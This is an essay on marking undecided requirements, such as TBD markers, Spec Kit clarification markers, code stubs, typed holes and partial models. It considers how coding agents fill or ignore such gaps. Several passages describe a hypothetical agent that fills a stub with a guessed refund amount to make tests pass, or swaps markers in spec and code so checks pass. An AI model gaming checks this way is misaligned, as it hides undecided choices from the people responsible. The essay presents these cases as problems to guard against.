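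The writer first puts a numbered marker in the requirement and an entry with the same number in the log. If the cancellation period also appears on the help page and in the email, all three places should refer to TBD-03, so that one decision settles them all.

The team then names a responsible person and a date. The person should be able to obtain a decision, so the example names the head of sales and not the developer. The team should base the date on the work that depends on the answer. NASA's *SWE-200*, which covers tracking changes to requirements, advises small projects to find their TBDs early and close all open gaps before implementation begins.

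The next practice is regular review. In a guide to early warning signs for its projects, NASA (2021) recommends measuring trends such as TBD and TBR closures at least once a quarter, and warns that some projects may need to do so more often. For a small project, NASA suggests a short meeting every two to four weeks. Managers also check the figures at milestones such as the preliminary design review, where they decide whether the project may move on.

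Finally, the marker is removed once the decision is made. Suppose the shop's owner chooses 30 days. The head of sales proposes the new wording, and whoever controls the baseline approves it. On a large project this is a committee called a change control board, though in a small shop it might be the owner and the lead developer. An editor then replaces "14 days (TBR-03)" with "30 days". The log entry stays, with the decision, its date and the name of the person who made it added. The tester moves the two checks from days 14 and 15 to days 30 and 31.

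Wheatcraft and Hill's *Getting Started on the Right Foot* describes how a NASA team had about three months in 2007 to write and baseline the requirements for the Constellation programme's space suit, because the agency wanted to invite bids from contractors that autumn. The team did not have time for all the research, testing and analysis, so it baselined the document with many TBDs and TBRs still open, which it judged acceptable given the schedule. Afterwards, a working group met weekly to discuss open markers and other problems, and a control board approved each change before anyone entered it in the requirements database.

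Reviewers raised 0.38 formal comments per requirement, compared with 2.94 for the parent document six months earlier. Wheatcraft and Hill credit continuous checking and training for the lower rate, but Wheatcraft worked for the firm that trained the team, and Hill helped to lead the project. They do not say how many markers were open or how many the team closed on time, so the case illustrates the procedure but does not show how well it works. Wheatcraft later became a principal author of INCOSE's guide, which has a rule against markers in a baseline, and he presumably had cases like the space suit in mind as exceptions.

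### What a count of markers can show

A log makes open items easy to count. According to NASA, a high or persistent number of TBDs and TBRs indicates that the requirements are incomplete, and more than ten TBDs, TBCs and TBRs in one software requirements document is a warning sign. The US National Defense Industrial Association's requirements metrics include a TBD/TBR "burn down", which records how the number of open markers falls over time.

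A fixed threshold does not account for the size of the document. NASA gives an invented example of seven documents with a total of 834 requirements and 66 open markers. One subsystem document has 15 markers for 300 requirements, or 5%, and would exceed the threshold. A document about an interface between two systems would not, even though it has five markers for 25 requirements, or 20%. The three interface documents together have 28 markers for 94 requirements, or 30%, while the other four have 38 for 740, or 5%. If these figures were real, it would make sense for a manager to look at the interfaces first.

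NASA automated such counts in the 1990s. "Automated Analysis of Requirement Specifications", a 1997 paper by William Wilson, Linda Rosenberg and Lawrence Hyatt, describes a tool that searched specifications for words and phrases they regarded as indicators of quality. It counted imperatives such as "shall", weak phrases such as "as appropriate", words such as "may" that leave an option open, and signs of incompleteness such as TBD. Reviewers could use the counts to find passages to improve and to compare documents. They could not use them to judge whether a requirement was correct, because the tool matched phrases and did not check them against what the customer wanted.

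A count of markers also misses gaps that nobody has marked. The refund ticket contains no TBD, so it would score perfectly despite its three gaps. Marking those gaps would improve the specification but worsen its score. Managers who reward a falling count may therefore encourage writers to delete markers or replace them with guesses. To find out whether a requirement was decided, a manager has to check how its entry was closed.

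### Open questions in public specifications

Several communities that write public specifications set aside a place for undecided points. Anyone proposing a major change to the programming language Rust writes an RFC ("request for comments") from a template that includes a section on unresolved questions. The template separates questions to settle before the community accepts the proposal, questions to settle during implementation but before the feature becomes stable, and related matters to leave for another time. This ties each question's deadline to a stage of the work, even if nobody can name a date.

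Python's equivalent, the PEP (Python Enhancement Proposal), can have an open issues section while it is a draft. This section records ideas that still need discussion, so that people do not start the same debate again. At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), editors often put a visible issue note next to the affected text of a draft. When a specification reaches the stage at which the W3C invites developers to implement it, the working group can also list some features as "at risk", which allows it to drop them later without repeating that stage. Like a TBR, this label applies to existing text that a developer could otherwise mistake for settled.

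A marker without an explanation can puzzle even an expert. *TEX 1.0 FTF*, a list of comments on a draft from the standards body Object Management Group (OMG), includes a question from a reviewer at the defence company Thales. He asked what "TBD" meant after finding a sentence about the data needed to display a set of military map symbols, followed only by "(TBD)". It could have meant that the authors had not chosen the data, or that they had not finished the paragraph. He would have known which if the draft had included IEEE's first item, the reason why the answer is missing.

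Some reviewers prefer to keep markers out of the published text. In January 2024, a reviewer of a specification for connecting medical devices asked HL7, a health-data standards organisation, to remove the TBD notes and the text around them, and to file issues in a tracker instead. The committee accepted the comment with modifications, by seven votes to none with one abstention. Moving the notes makes the published text cleaner, and a tracker is a better place to assign work. But anyone who has only the specification, which could easily include a coding agent, can no longer tell an undecided requirement from an ordinary omission.

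### Delay and hardened estimates

Some engineers object that a TBD makes it too easy to put off a decision. Ayers, a former programme manager who writes about project risk, lists TBDs first among the ways requirements endanger a project. In his experience, managers want work to begin on time, so they press engineers to release requirements too early. The designers start with what they have, and must redo some or all of their work when the missing requirements arrive. Subcontractors who receive revised requirements usually charge more and take longer.

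Deadlines and milestone reviews are meant to prevent this, and INCOSE's rule goes further by keeping the markers out of the baseline. These measures help only if somebody is willing to hold up the project over an open marker. In Ayers's account, the damage comes from starting work without the decision. Without the TBD, the designers would have made the same guess with less warning. But a TBD does harm if it lets people feel they have dealt with a question by writing it down.

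The other common worry is that the provisional number in a TBR will become policy without being reconsidered. Someone eventually has to fill in a blank, but a provisional number can be used as it is. The shop's developers write 14 into the program, the tests pass, and customer service puts it in its standard replies. By the due date, confirming the estimate is much less work than reconsidering it.

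NASA's safeguards are the rationale, the named person and the rule that teams should confirm their assumptions before baselining a document. INCOSE treats a TBR as just as unresolved as a TBD, so adding a number does not make a requirement ready for the baseline. Developers can also keep the period in a single setting, which makes it easy to change from 14 to 30 later. Even so, the person who confirms the estimate may do so without much thought, which is another reason to prefer a blank when the choice matters and there is little evidence for any particular value.

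### Why the practice needs a reader who stops

Ayers describes the TBD as a placeholder that notifies the reader that someone has to define the requirement. It does not stop the reader from filling in a number such as 14, and by his own account people under pressure carry on regardless. Still, an engineer who reads "within TBD-03 days" normally knows the convention, can look up the entry, and knows the head of sales or can find her. The engineer can also work on something else until 12 June.

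A coding agent may lack all of these. It might treat the TBD as a blank to fill, as it would an unfinished function. If the log is in another system, the agent may see the marker but not the reason or the responsible person. A due date three weeks away doesn't help an agent whose run ends in ten minutes, unless it can leave that part unfinished and someone restarts it later. HiL-Bench does not show how often agents ignore explicit markers, because its annotators had to leave the gaps unmarked. GitHub's Spec Kit is an attempt to adapt the convention to agents, with a "needs clarification" marker in the specification.

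A TBR also depends on the reader to keep the marker with the value. An engineer who copies "14 days (TBR-03)" into a program should include the marker as a comment. If an agent leaves the marker out, the next person to read the code has no reason to doubt the number.

Software can do some of the checking. INCOSE points out that automated checks of requirements have to be adjustable, since a TBx marker is legitimate in an early draft but a defect in a baseline. But a program that searches for "TBD" cannot detect whether anyone has made the decision. An agent with permission to edit both the specification and the code could replace "TBD-03" with 14 in both, and the check would pass. On the space suit project, a change like that would have had to go through the control board first.

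## Forms of gap marker: text, code stubs and partial models

A team can put a gap marker in the specification's text, the code, or a formal model of the program's behaviour. The choice determines what software can check. A search finds a marker in text, a compiler or a test run can find one in code, and an analysis of a model can show which of the shop's promises depend on how the gap is filled.

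### A question instead of a TBD

GitHub's Spec Kit uses a text marker, `[NEEDS CLARIFICATION: specific question]`. The *Feature Specification* in the repository of notex.nvim, an editor plug-in, is a copy of an early Spec Kit template. It requires the agent to write this marker wherever it would otherwise have to assume something. The next instruction is "Don't guess", illustrated by a request for a "login system" that does not mention how users log in. The template also instructs the agent to "think like a tester" and fail any requirement too vague to test.

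For the refund ticket, an agent that followed these instructions might write:

```
FR-001  Customers MUST be able to cancel an order
        [NEEDS CLARIFICATION: Until when? A number of days after
        purchase or delivery, or until the parcel leaves the
        warehouse?]

FR-002  The system MUST refund the price of the goods.
        [NEEDS CLARIFICATION: Does the refund also include the
        shipping charge?]

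FR-003  The system MUST pay refunds above €100
        [NEEDS CLARIFICATION: The help page promises automatic
        refunds, but finance policy requires approval. Which
        applies?]
```

A bare TBD would almost be enough for the first gap, since "within TBD days" shows that a number is missing, but that wording already fixes the limit as a number of days. For the second gap, the TBD in "the shop shall refund TBD" could stand for the amount, the method or the timing. The third gap has no obvious place for a TBD, because the help page and the finance policy are each complete but conflict with each other.

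A question also saves work later, because the shop's owner can answer it without reading the rest of the specification and an agent can forward it word for word. Anyone who reads the reply can tell whether it settles the point. For example, "whatever is usual" does not. To write the question, the agent has to work out the alternatives, and it may find more than it first expected.

But a badly written question can do harm by hiding an option. "14 or 30 days?", for example, leaves out accepting cancellations until the parcel leaves the warehouse. Even the template's examples only partly follow its rule. One notes that the login method is unspecified and lists three possibilities, but the other says only "retention period not specified", which names the undecided item without asking a question about it.

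Spec Kitty is a tool related to Spec Kit, and its essay *Specification-Driven Development (SDD)* is adapted from Spec Kit's. The essay claims that compulsory markers prevent silent assumptions, but it gives no measurements. An agent can mark an assumption only if it notices that it is making one, and in HiL-Bench the GPT models seldom detected a gap.

Later versions of Spec Kit are less strict. The agent should now make an informed guess where a reasonable default exists, record it in an Assumptions section, and keep markers for a few important choices that have no such default. The early template gave login methods and data retention as its two examples of what to mark, but both are now on a list of things the agent need not ask about. Recording an assumption instead of asking is sensible for a retry count but riskier for the refund ticket, because an agent could easily regard 14 days as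 standard practice in online retail and never mark the cancellation period.

### A complete marker

Spec Kit's marker contains a question and nothing else, so an agent that finds one may not know whom to ask, what to build in the meantime or how much damage a provisional answer would do. This version of the shipping marker supplies what is missing:

```
FR-002  The system MUST refund the price of the goods.
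        [NEEDS CLARIFICATION: Does the refund also include the
        shipping charge?
          id:        REF-Q2
          affects:   refund amount on orders with paid shipping;
                     whether a refund exceeds €100 (FR-003);
                     the confirmation email
          owner:     head of sales
          continue:  yes, but do not switch on real refunds
          default:   goods only, in the test shop;
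                     none in the live shop]
```

The `affects` field lists the other code that the agent should treat as provisional. Without it, an agent working on the confirmation email would have no reason to look at FR-002. The `continue` field gives the agent a middle course when it finds an open question. Otherwise, the agent may abandon the whole feature because one amount is undecided, or build everything, including the part that pays real customers.

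The `default` field distinguishes assumptions the team has permitted from ones the agent invented. Writing "None" is also useful, because an agent might otherwise take a missing default as permission to choose. Limiting the default to the test shop lets developers try the whole feature without paying anyone the wrong amount.

Most of these fields are an extension of Spec Kit, and they come from older requirements practice:

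| Field | Spec Kit's marker | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Yes | IEEE's note of why the answer is missing |
| Affected behaviour | Only the requirement that contains the marker | Numbered TBDs that several passages share |
| Owner | No | The responsible person in IEEE 830 |
| Whether work may continue | Not for individual markers | Rust's division of open questions by stage of work |
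| Default | No; a separate section lists assumptions | The provisional value in a TBR |

A program can count the open questions, reject a marker without an owner, and confirm that each number appears only once. Spec Kitty's `accept` command, for example, searches the specification, the plan and the task list for leftover markers before it records a feature as finished. But a search for the exact phrase will miss a marker typed as "NEED CLARIFICATION", and no search can determine whether the question is a good one or whether the code uses only the permitted default.

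### Stubs that fail when reached

A stub is a short placeholder for unwritten code. In Rust, `todo!()` compiles in place of a value of any type and stops the program with the message "not yet implemented" if execution reaches it. Scala's `???` does much the same by throwing a `NotImplementedError`.

Python has an exception with the same name. But Python programmers also raise it in a general class to show that more specific classes must supply a method, so a team that wants to mark gaps should define its own variety:

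```
class Undecided(NotImplementedError):
    """The shop has not decided this point."""

def refund_amount(order):
    if order.shipping == 0:
        return order.goods
    raise Undecided("REF-Q2: does a refund include shipping?")
```

For an order with free shipping, both answers to REF-Q2 give the same amount, so this code returns it. The €40 order works normally. For the €110 order with €8 shipping, the program stops and displays the question, so a tester who tries that order finds the gap immediately, which was not possible with Program A or Program B.

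A stub's failure is visible only if something runs the stub. If a team tests only the €40 order, every test will pass, so the team should also search the code for stubs before release. Rust's code checker, Clippy, has an optional rule that rejects `todo!()` whether or not a test reaches it. Other code can also hide the failure by catching every exception and continuing.

The position of the stub also matters. If the program marks the order as cancelled before it calls `refund_amount`, the customer may lose both her order and her money. The program should calculate the refund before it changes anything.

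Programmers can also mark a gap with a pending test. The JavaScript test tool Jest accepts a test that has only a title, such as `test.todo("refund of the shipping charge")`, and lists it as still to be written. In RSpec, a test tool for Ruby, programmers can mark a complete test as pending. RSpec still runs the test and reports an error if it passes, so programmers don't forget to remove the "pending" label once the work is done.

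### Why an agent may fill the stub

Suppose the shop already has a test that cancels the €110 order and checks that the customer receives a confirmation. The stub makes that test fail. A developer tells an agent to make all the tests pass, and the agent replaces the last line of `refund_amount` with `return order.goods + order.shipping`. The test now passes, but it would also have passed with `return order.goods`, and nothing in the finished function shows that the refund amount was undecided.

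A stub also closely resembles an ordinary programming exercise. In many coding benchmarks, a model has to complete a function that has a name and a description but no body. An agent has little reason to treat `todo!()` differently from such an exercise unless the stub's message or the agent's instructions make clear that a person has to decide the behaviour first.

A test can reverse the incentive by requiring the gap to stay open:

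```
def test_shipping_question_is_open():          # REF-Q2
    with pytest.raises(Undecided):
        refund_amount(Order(goods=110, shipping=8))
```

This test passes while the stub is there and fails when anyone replaces it with an amount. To guess an amount, an agent would have to delete or change the test, and a reviewer is more likely to notice a deleted test named after an open question than one plausible line of arithmetic. The test for the confirmation would need to use the provisional amount from the test shop or be postponed. Otherwise the agent cannot pass both tests.

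### Typed holes

Some languages let a programmer leave out a single expression. In Haskell, a name that starts with an underscore and has no definition acts as a typed hole:

```
refundAmount :: Order -> Cents
refundAmount order = goods order + _shippingPart
```

The compiler checks everything around the hole and reports that `_shippingPart` must be an amount in cents. It also lists the variables available at that point and may suggest expressions of the right type. By default the compiler treats the hole as an error and produces no program, but programmers can choose a warning instead, and the program then fails only when it tries to use the missing value.

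Agda, a language in which programmers can also write mathematical proofs, has similar holes. Other files cannot import a file with open holes unless the file's author explicitly allows it. Hazel, a research language from the University of Michigan, goes further by running the code around a hole. For the €110 order, it could display 110 plus a hole, whereas the Python stub produces only an error. Hazel's result includes everything the shop has decided so far, which is that the customer gets the price of the goods and possibly something more.

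The hole is more precise than the stub because it marks only the undecided part of the sum. The compiler still cannot determine the right value, since zero and the shipping charge are both amounts in cents. Types help even less with the cancellation period, for which 14 and 30 are both valid whole numbers.

Programmers normally use typed holes as a writing aid, and language models can fill them. "Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes", a 2024 paper by Andrew Blinn and colleagues, uses the type of a hole in Hazel and the definitions around it to help a model write the missing code. This helps when the missing part is ordinary programming. A hole used as a gap marker needs an instruction not to fill it, so it should at least have the number of the open question in its name or beside it.

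### Required and allowed steps

A model can describe gaps before any code exists. A transition system is a diagram of a program's possible states, connected by arrows for the actions that take it from one state to another. *A modal process logic* (Larsen and Thomsen, 1988) introduced a logic for loose specifications of communicating programs, so that engineers could break down a proof about a combined system into simpler proofs about its parts. This work led to modal transition systems, which have two kinds of arrow, called must and may transitions. Every finished program has to include the must transitions and is allowed to include the may transitions.

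The conflict over refunds above €100 could look like this:

| From | Action | To | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | Customer cancels | Cancelled | Must |
| Cancelled | Shop pays refund | Refunded | May |
| Cancelled | Shop asks finance | Waiting | May |
| Waiting | Shop pays refund | Refunded | Must |

For simplicity, finance always approves in this model. The help page corresponds to the second row, and finance policy to the third and fourth.

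Aceto, Fábregas and colleagues (2024), in *On the specification of modal systems*, give the formal definition. A modal transition system has a set of states P and two sets of arrows, with the condition that every must transition is also a may transition, because whatever the specification requires it also has to allow. Making a decision means refining the system, by removing may transitions or turning them into must transitions. More exactly, a state q refines a state p if some relation R connects p to q and, for every pair of states p and q that R connects:

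1. if p has a must transition for an action a to a state p′, then q has a must transition for a to some q′, and R connects p′ to q′;
2. if q has a may transition for an action a to a state q′, then p has a may transition for a to some p′, and R connects p′ to q′.

The first condition keeps every obligation, and the second prevents the refined system from doing anything new. Once every may transition is also a must transition, no choices remain, and the result is an ordinary transition system, or implementation.

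A program can check both conditions automatically for any finite model. Suppose an agent decides to give customers a voucher instead of a refund. The model of its program has an arrow for "shop issues voucher" from the Cancelled state, but the specification has no matching may transition, so the check fails on the second condition. This check is stronger than a text search because it catches invented behaviour as well as leftover markers. But it requires a faithful model of the agent's program, which takes work to produce.

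The check can also be too strict. *Non-reducible Modal Transition Systems* (2023) notes that modal refinement is not complete. If a specification passes the check, every implementation of it is also an implementation of the original, but a specification can fail even when everything it permits would be acceptable.

A plain modal transition system is awkward as a gap marker because each may transition is a separate choice. The refund model has two may transitions, so it has four implementations. One follows the help page, one follows finance policy, one includes both transitions and may do either, and one includes neither, which leaves the customer with a cancelled order and no refund. All four pass the check, but the shop would accept only the first two.

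The other difficulty is that "may", in this theory, lets an implementer include the arrow or leave it out, so the choice is delegated to the implementer. An agent that picks the help page over finance policy has therefore satisfied the specification. To turn the arrows into a gap marker, the team has to add that a particular person will choose between them.

### Eight possible systems

"Partial Models: Towards Modeling and Reasoning with Uncertainty", a 2012 paper by Michalis Famelis, Rick Salay and Marsha Chechik, addresses undecided points more directly. The engineer marks the parts of a model that may or may not belong in it and adds a logical formula specifying which combinations are possible. For the policy conflict, the formula would require exactly one of the two arrows from the Cancelled state, which rules out the case where the customer gets no refund.

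A partial model then stands for a whole set of possible systems. Suppose the shop has narrowed its three gaps to yes-or-no questions. Does a refund include shipping? Does finance have to approve refunds above €100? Is the cancellation period 30 days from purchase, rather than 14? Any combination of answers is possible, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 systems. Take a customer who bought €96 of goods, paid €8 for shipping and cancels on day 10:

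| Shipping included | Finance approval | Period | Refund | Refund no more than she paid | Could still cancel on day 45 | Paid without waiting for finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 14 days | €96 | True | False | True |
| No | No | 30 days | €96 | True | False | True |
| No | Yes | 14 days | €96 | True | False | True |
| No | Yes | 30 days | €96 | True | False | True |
| Yes | No | 14 days | €104 | True | False | True |
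| Yes | No | 30 days | €104 | True | False | True |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | €104 | True | False | False |
| Yes | Yes | 30 days | €104 | True | False | False |

The shop can already promise that it will never refund more than the customer paid, because that holds in all eight systems. Cancelling on day 45 is impossible in all of them. If marketing has advertised a 60-day cancellation period, no combination of answers to the three questions will allow it, and someone has to change the options.

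Only the last property is undecided. It fails when a refund includes shipping and finance has to approve large refunds, whatever the cancellation period. If the shop wants to promise this customer an immediate refund, it can therefore leave the period open for now. It may need only one of the other two answers, because the promise holds if either finance drops its approval rule or the shop keeps the shipping charge.

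A gap needs an answer now only if it leaves an important property undecided, but it can be difficult to decide which properties are important. The property "A customer can cancel on day 20" depends on the cancellation period, so if the shop adds it to its list, the period becomes urgent. A gap that affects nothing on the list is not necessarily a delegated choice, because the list may be too short.

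Listing every system soon becomes impractical, because twenty yes-or-no gaps give 1,048,576 combinations. Famelis, Salay and Chechik use a solver, a program that searches for a combination of values that makes a formula true. Let Φ be the formula for the possible systems and P the property. The solver looks for a system in which Φ and P both hold, and then for one in which Φ holds and P does not:

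| A system with P | A system without P | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Found | None exists | P is true in all possible systems |
| None exists | Found | P is false in all possible systems |
| Found | Found | P is undecided |
| None exists | None exists | No system satisfies Φ |

In the last case, the shop's statements contradict each other, and the team has to withdraw one before it can check anything else. Two searches can still take a long time in the worst case, but solvers often handle much larger formulas well.

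Other methods use a third truth value. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models* (2017), every formula is true, false or "?". An example in *From model checking to a temporal proof for partial models* (2017) gives the result "maybe" because the property depends on one proposition whose value is unknown in two states. Knowing the proposition and the states helps whoever has to write the clarifying question see exactly where the decision matters.

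Calculating with the third value can give "?" even when the answer is already determined. If "the refund includes shipping" has the value "?", then so does "the refund does not include shipping", and joining the two with "or" gives "?" again, although the joined statement is true in all eight systems. A team that relied on this calculation might ask the shop's owner a question whose answer could not affect the property. Checking the possible systems with a solver avoids this mistake.

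Salay, Chechik, Jennifer Horkoff and Alessio Di Sandro applied the approach to requirements in "Managing Requirements Uncertainty with Partial Models" (2013). Their notation can mark a part that may be absent, a part that may become several, two parts that may be the same, and a model that is incomplete as a whole. In the refund model, "notify the customer" might become an email and a text message, and "finance" and "head of sales" might be the same person in a small shop.

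### Cost and suitability

Each form suits some of the shop's gaps better than others:

| Gap | Text | Code | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation period | A question can ask for both the number and the starting point | An empty setting works better than a stub | Needs a list of possible periods |
| Shipping charge | One sentence is enough | A stub or typed hole marks the exact calculation | Shows which promises depend on it |
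| Policy conflict | The question can quote both sources | A stub blocks refunds above €100 but does not explain the conflict | A formula allows either policy but not both |

Text markers take the least effort to write, and the shop's owner can read them. Their use is also the easiest to document, at least roughly. GitHub reports more than 96,000 stars for Spec Kit and 30 integrations with coding agents and similar tools. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest in the toolkit but not how many teams write or answer its markers. Lossless Group's *Spec Kit*, an independent profile, recommends treating a marker as "a feature, not a defect", but considers the toolkit's six documents excessive for small bug fixes and one-line changes. A team can add a marker to a one-sentence ticket without writing any of those documents.

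Stubs also take a developer almost no effort to write, and `todo!()` and `???` come with their languages. But they can mark a gap only after someone has written the surrounding code, and by then the agent may already have made other decisions that depend on how the gap is filled. The shop's owner is also unlikely to read them. Few commercial programs use languages that support typed holes well.

Models take by far the most work, because engineers have to learn the notation, build the model, and keep it consistent with both the specification and the code. *30 years of modal transition systems* (Křetínský, 2017) surveys a large body of work on extensions, checking methods and tools, most of it from research. For an ordinary refund feature, a handwritten table of eight rows gives most of the benefit. A full model makes more sense for a payment protocol or a medical device, where many gaps interact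 and a wrong combination could do serious harm.

A team can also combine the forms by putting the same number, such as REF-Q2, in the specification, the stub and the test.

### What readers infer from unmarked text

Marking one gap can make the others harder to notice. The original ticket is a single sentence, which obviously cannot cover a whole refund feature, so a developer has reason to doubt everything in it. If someone adds a careful question about shipping, the ticket looks as though an expert has examined it. The developer may then assume that half-shipped orders need no special treatment, when nobody has thought about them. An agent could draw the same conclusion, particularly if it has been told that every ambiguity has a marker.

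The definition of a modal transition system creates this problem, because it forbids any arrow that nobody has drawn. If the engineer forgets that a customer's card may have expired, the specification forbids the program to pay by bank transfer instead, and a program that leaves the customer unpaid passes the check. Aceto and colleagues describe a state that allows every action, requires none, and always leads back to itself, so any behaviour refines it. The engineer could draw an arrow for "card has expired" to that state to show that nobody has considered what happens next.

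Salay and colleagues' label for an incomplete model has a similar purpose, and a text specification can have such a label too. Below its three questions, the refund specification might include the line "Checked for gaps: amount, approval, period. Not yet checked: expired cards, half-shipped orders, discounts." This line cannot list cases that nobody has thought of, but it shows which parts someone has checked and which known parts still need checking.

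## Finding the gaps that need a marker

Ways to find the gaps in a text such as the refund ticket include going through a checklist, comparing several programs written from it, constructing example orders on which two readings give different results, and looking for assumptions behind individual words.

### Going through a checklist

In Spec Kit, the user can run `/speckit.clarify` after the agent has written the specification and before it starts on the plan. The agent rates the specification as clear, partial or missing in each of eight categories. It then turns the weak points into candidate questions and ranks them by impact times uncertainty. Impact is high if the answer would change the architecture, the data or the user's experience, and uncertainty is high if there are several reasonable readings.

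The agent asks at most five questions, one at a time, and suggests an answer to each. It then reports its rating for each category and advises the user either to start planning or to run another session.

The documentation gives no scale for the two factors. With invented scores from 1 to 5, a run on the refund ticket might look like this:

| Category | Rating | Candidate question | Impact × uncertainty |
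|---|---|---|---|
| Functional scope and behaviour | Partial | Until when can a customer cancel? | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Edge cases and failures | Missing | What if half the order has shipped? | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Domain and data model | Partial | Can a customer cancel a single item? | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Terminology | Partial | Does "refund" include shipping? | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Integration and dependencies | Missing | What if the customer's card has expired? | 3 × 4 = 12 |
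| Interaction and user experience | Missing | What does the customer see while she waits? | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Performance, security and other qualities | Missing | How soon must the money arrive? | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Constraints and trade-offs | Missing | Does anyone have to approve a refund? | 5 × 1 = 5 |

The agent asks the top five questions about the one-sentence ticket. They cover the cancellation period, the shipping charge, and two cases nobody had thought about before: the expired card and the half-shipped order.

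But the question about approval comes last, although it concerns one of the ticket's three original gaps. The help page and the finance policy are in other files, so anyone who reads only the ticket will assume that the program pays without approval. An agent that had also read the finance policy might put the uncertainty at 4, which would give a score of 20 and push the question about the expired card off the list. The agent estimates the uncertainty itself, so the formula gives its lowest ranks to the points on which the agent is confident but wrong.

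The user can steer the scan by adding a hint such as "focus on payments and approval", but only if she already suspects where the gap is. She can also run a second session to get past the limit of five. The limit is less of a problem because the command leaves details such as logging formats and variable names to the planning phase, and most of these are delegated choices.

A more serious weakness is that the command normally runs on a specification that an agent has already expanded from the ticket. If the agent added "within 14 days", the scan finds a precise, testable limit and rates the category as clear. The team would have to compare the specification with the original ticket to see that the number came from the agent.

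### A longer list from real projects

The choice of categories determines what a scan can find. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, October 2026) has 40 practices in ten quality dimensions, derived from an international standard and from specifications in public projects.

Seven of the ten dimensions, including unambiguity, completeness and consistency, come from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148. The other three, developed from the standard and the documentation of spec-driven tools, cover dependencies, the separation of required behaviour from design decisions, and the information an agent needs for planning.

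A search of GitHub produced 850 candidate projects, of which 114 met the study's criteria. Two researchers scored each project from 0 to 3 on every dimension. In two trial rounds, they agreed on 80% and then 83% of the scores. The researchers then studied the top fifth of projects in each dimension, labelled 5,675 passages, and grouped the labels into practices. They found no further practices in thirty blog posts, guides and similar sources.

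Two of the 40 practices concern open decisions. One, under unambiguity, is to put a marker such as `[NEEDS CLARIFICATION]` where the meaning is unresolved. The other, under completeness, is to track all unresolved items, much like a TBD log. Of the 15 practitioners Claudino and colleagues interviewed, nine strongly agreed with the marker and 11 endorsed the tracking. One explained that an agent that meets an open decision may "just assume something". Another was less worried about failures of outside services because he expected an agent to ask when something fails. Results from HiL-Bench suggest that his expectation is optimistic.

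A specification can also list a case without deciding it. One of the projects had a table of edge cases in which the entry for nearly flat triangles was "Filter or robust epsilon". Someone had written down two solutions but had not chosen between them. A scan that checks only whether edge cases are present would pass this entry, and an agent would then pick one of the two solutions itself.

Claudino and colleagues packaged the framework as instructions that an agent can use to review or revise a specification. In one example, the agent found that a project's instructions required a file but omitted the setup step needed to create it. The agent added the step, because it could find the answer in the project's files, and turned the policies that the text left open into questions. It was right to look up the missing fact and ask about the missing decisions. The agent must also distinguish practices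 that do not apply from information that is missing, which should reduce needless questions. The researchers gave only examples and did not measure how reliably the agent finds gaps.

In the top-scoring third of projects, 11.8% of commits (saved changes to the code) were bug fixes, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. This is weak evidence for gap markers because the score adds up all ten dimensions and the comparison does not control for differences between projects. For example, the top third had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third. The number of bugs per thousand lines, as counted by an analysis tool, did not differ significantly between the two groups.

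### Comparing several programs

A different approach is to have a model write several programs from the same specification and see whether they behave alike. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) is the best-known early version. It has four stages:

1. A model writes test inputs, and a program varies them to get more.
2. The tool runs several generated programs on these inputs and compares the outputs.
3. If the outputs differ, the model reasons about the possible cause and writes clarifying questions.
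4. The tool adds the answers to the requirement, and the model writes the final code.

Suppose a model writes five programs for the refund ticket. Programs 1 to 3 allow 14 days and refund the shipping charge, Program 4 allows 14 days but refunds only the goods, and Program 5 allows 30 days and refunds the shipping charge. The tool starts with a simple order and changes one thing at a time:

| Order | Programs 1 to 3 | Program 4 | Program 5 |
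|---|---|---|---|
| €40 of goods, free shipping, cancelled the same day | €40 | €40 | €40 |
| The same, but with €8 shipping | €48 | €40 | €48 |
| The same as the first, but cancelled on day 20 | Refusal | Refusal | €40 |
| The same as the first, but with €110 of goods | €110 at once | €110 at once | €110 at once |

The second row exposes the gap about shipping, and the third exposes the one about the cancellation period. Each order differs from the first in only one respect, so that difference is also a good guide to what needs clarifying. The method's main advantage over a checklist is that it does not require the model to be uncertain about anything.

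The last row shows how the method fails. All five programs pay €110 at once, because a model without the finance policy has no basis for generating anything else. The outputs agree, so the tool finds no gap, even though all five programs break the policy.

More samples help only if the model sometimes makes a different choice. Suppose there are two possible choices and the model makes the usual one with probability p. The chance that n programs all agree is then

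pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model is equally likely to choose either of two behaviours, five programs all agree only 6% of the time, so comparing them nearly always reveals the gap, provided that one of the inputs makes the programs behave differently. If the model makes the usual choice 95% of the time, five programs agree 77% of the time and twenty still agree 36% of the time. If it always makes the same choice, comparing programs will not reveal the gap, however many are generated.

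Agreement is therefore weakest as evidence where a model has a strong habit. Bai and colleagues' results suggest that adding agents may not help if they all run on the same model. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that agents reviewing code against the same requirements and context share the same premises, so they can all overlook the same omission.

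The method also raises false alarms. Outputs can differ because of a delegated choice, such as the retry count, or because one of the programs has a bug. Someone still has to judge whether the difference in behaviour matters, as Fang and colleagues require before *CONTRA* outputs a question.

### Constructing the awkward order

Krentsel and colleagues propose that an agent consider the plausible readings of a requirement, construct a case in which those readings call for different behaviour, and ask the person responsible about it. The agent can find such cases with established testing techniques such as fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs.

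A specific example can reveal gaps even in a requirement that looks settled. Suppose a shop gives customers 14 days to cancel an order. A customer orders at 23:50 on 1 June and cancels at noon on 15 June. If the period lasts 14 times 24 hours, she has nearly twelve hours left. If 1 June counts as the first day, the period ended at the end of 14 June. The shop's owner may never have thought about how to count the days, but she can probably say whether this customer should get a refund.

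Krentsel and colleagues give the same reason for using concrete cases: people often find it easier to judge a particular behaviour than to state the general rule. TiCoder, a tool described in *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (2025), similarly generates test cases to help users clarify what they want.

A corner case can also expose a rule that the agent has invented. One example from Krentsel and colleagues is a program that silently drops duplicate refund requests. This rule stops a shop from paying the same refund twice, but it can also block a valid request. For example, a customer might order two identical mugs for €30 each, then cancel one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Both requests name the same order, product and amount, so the program would drop the second and the shop would keep €30 that it owes her.

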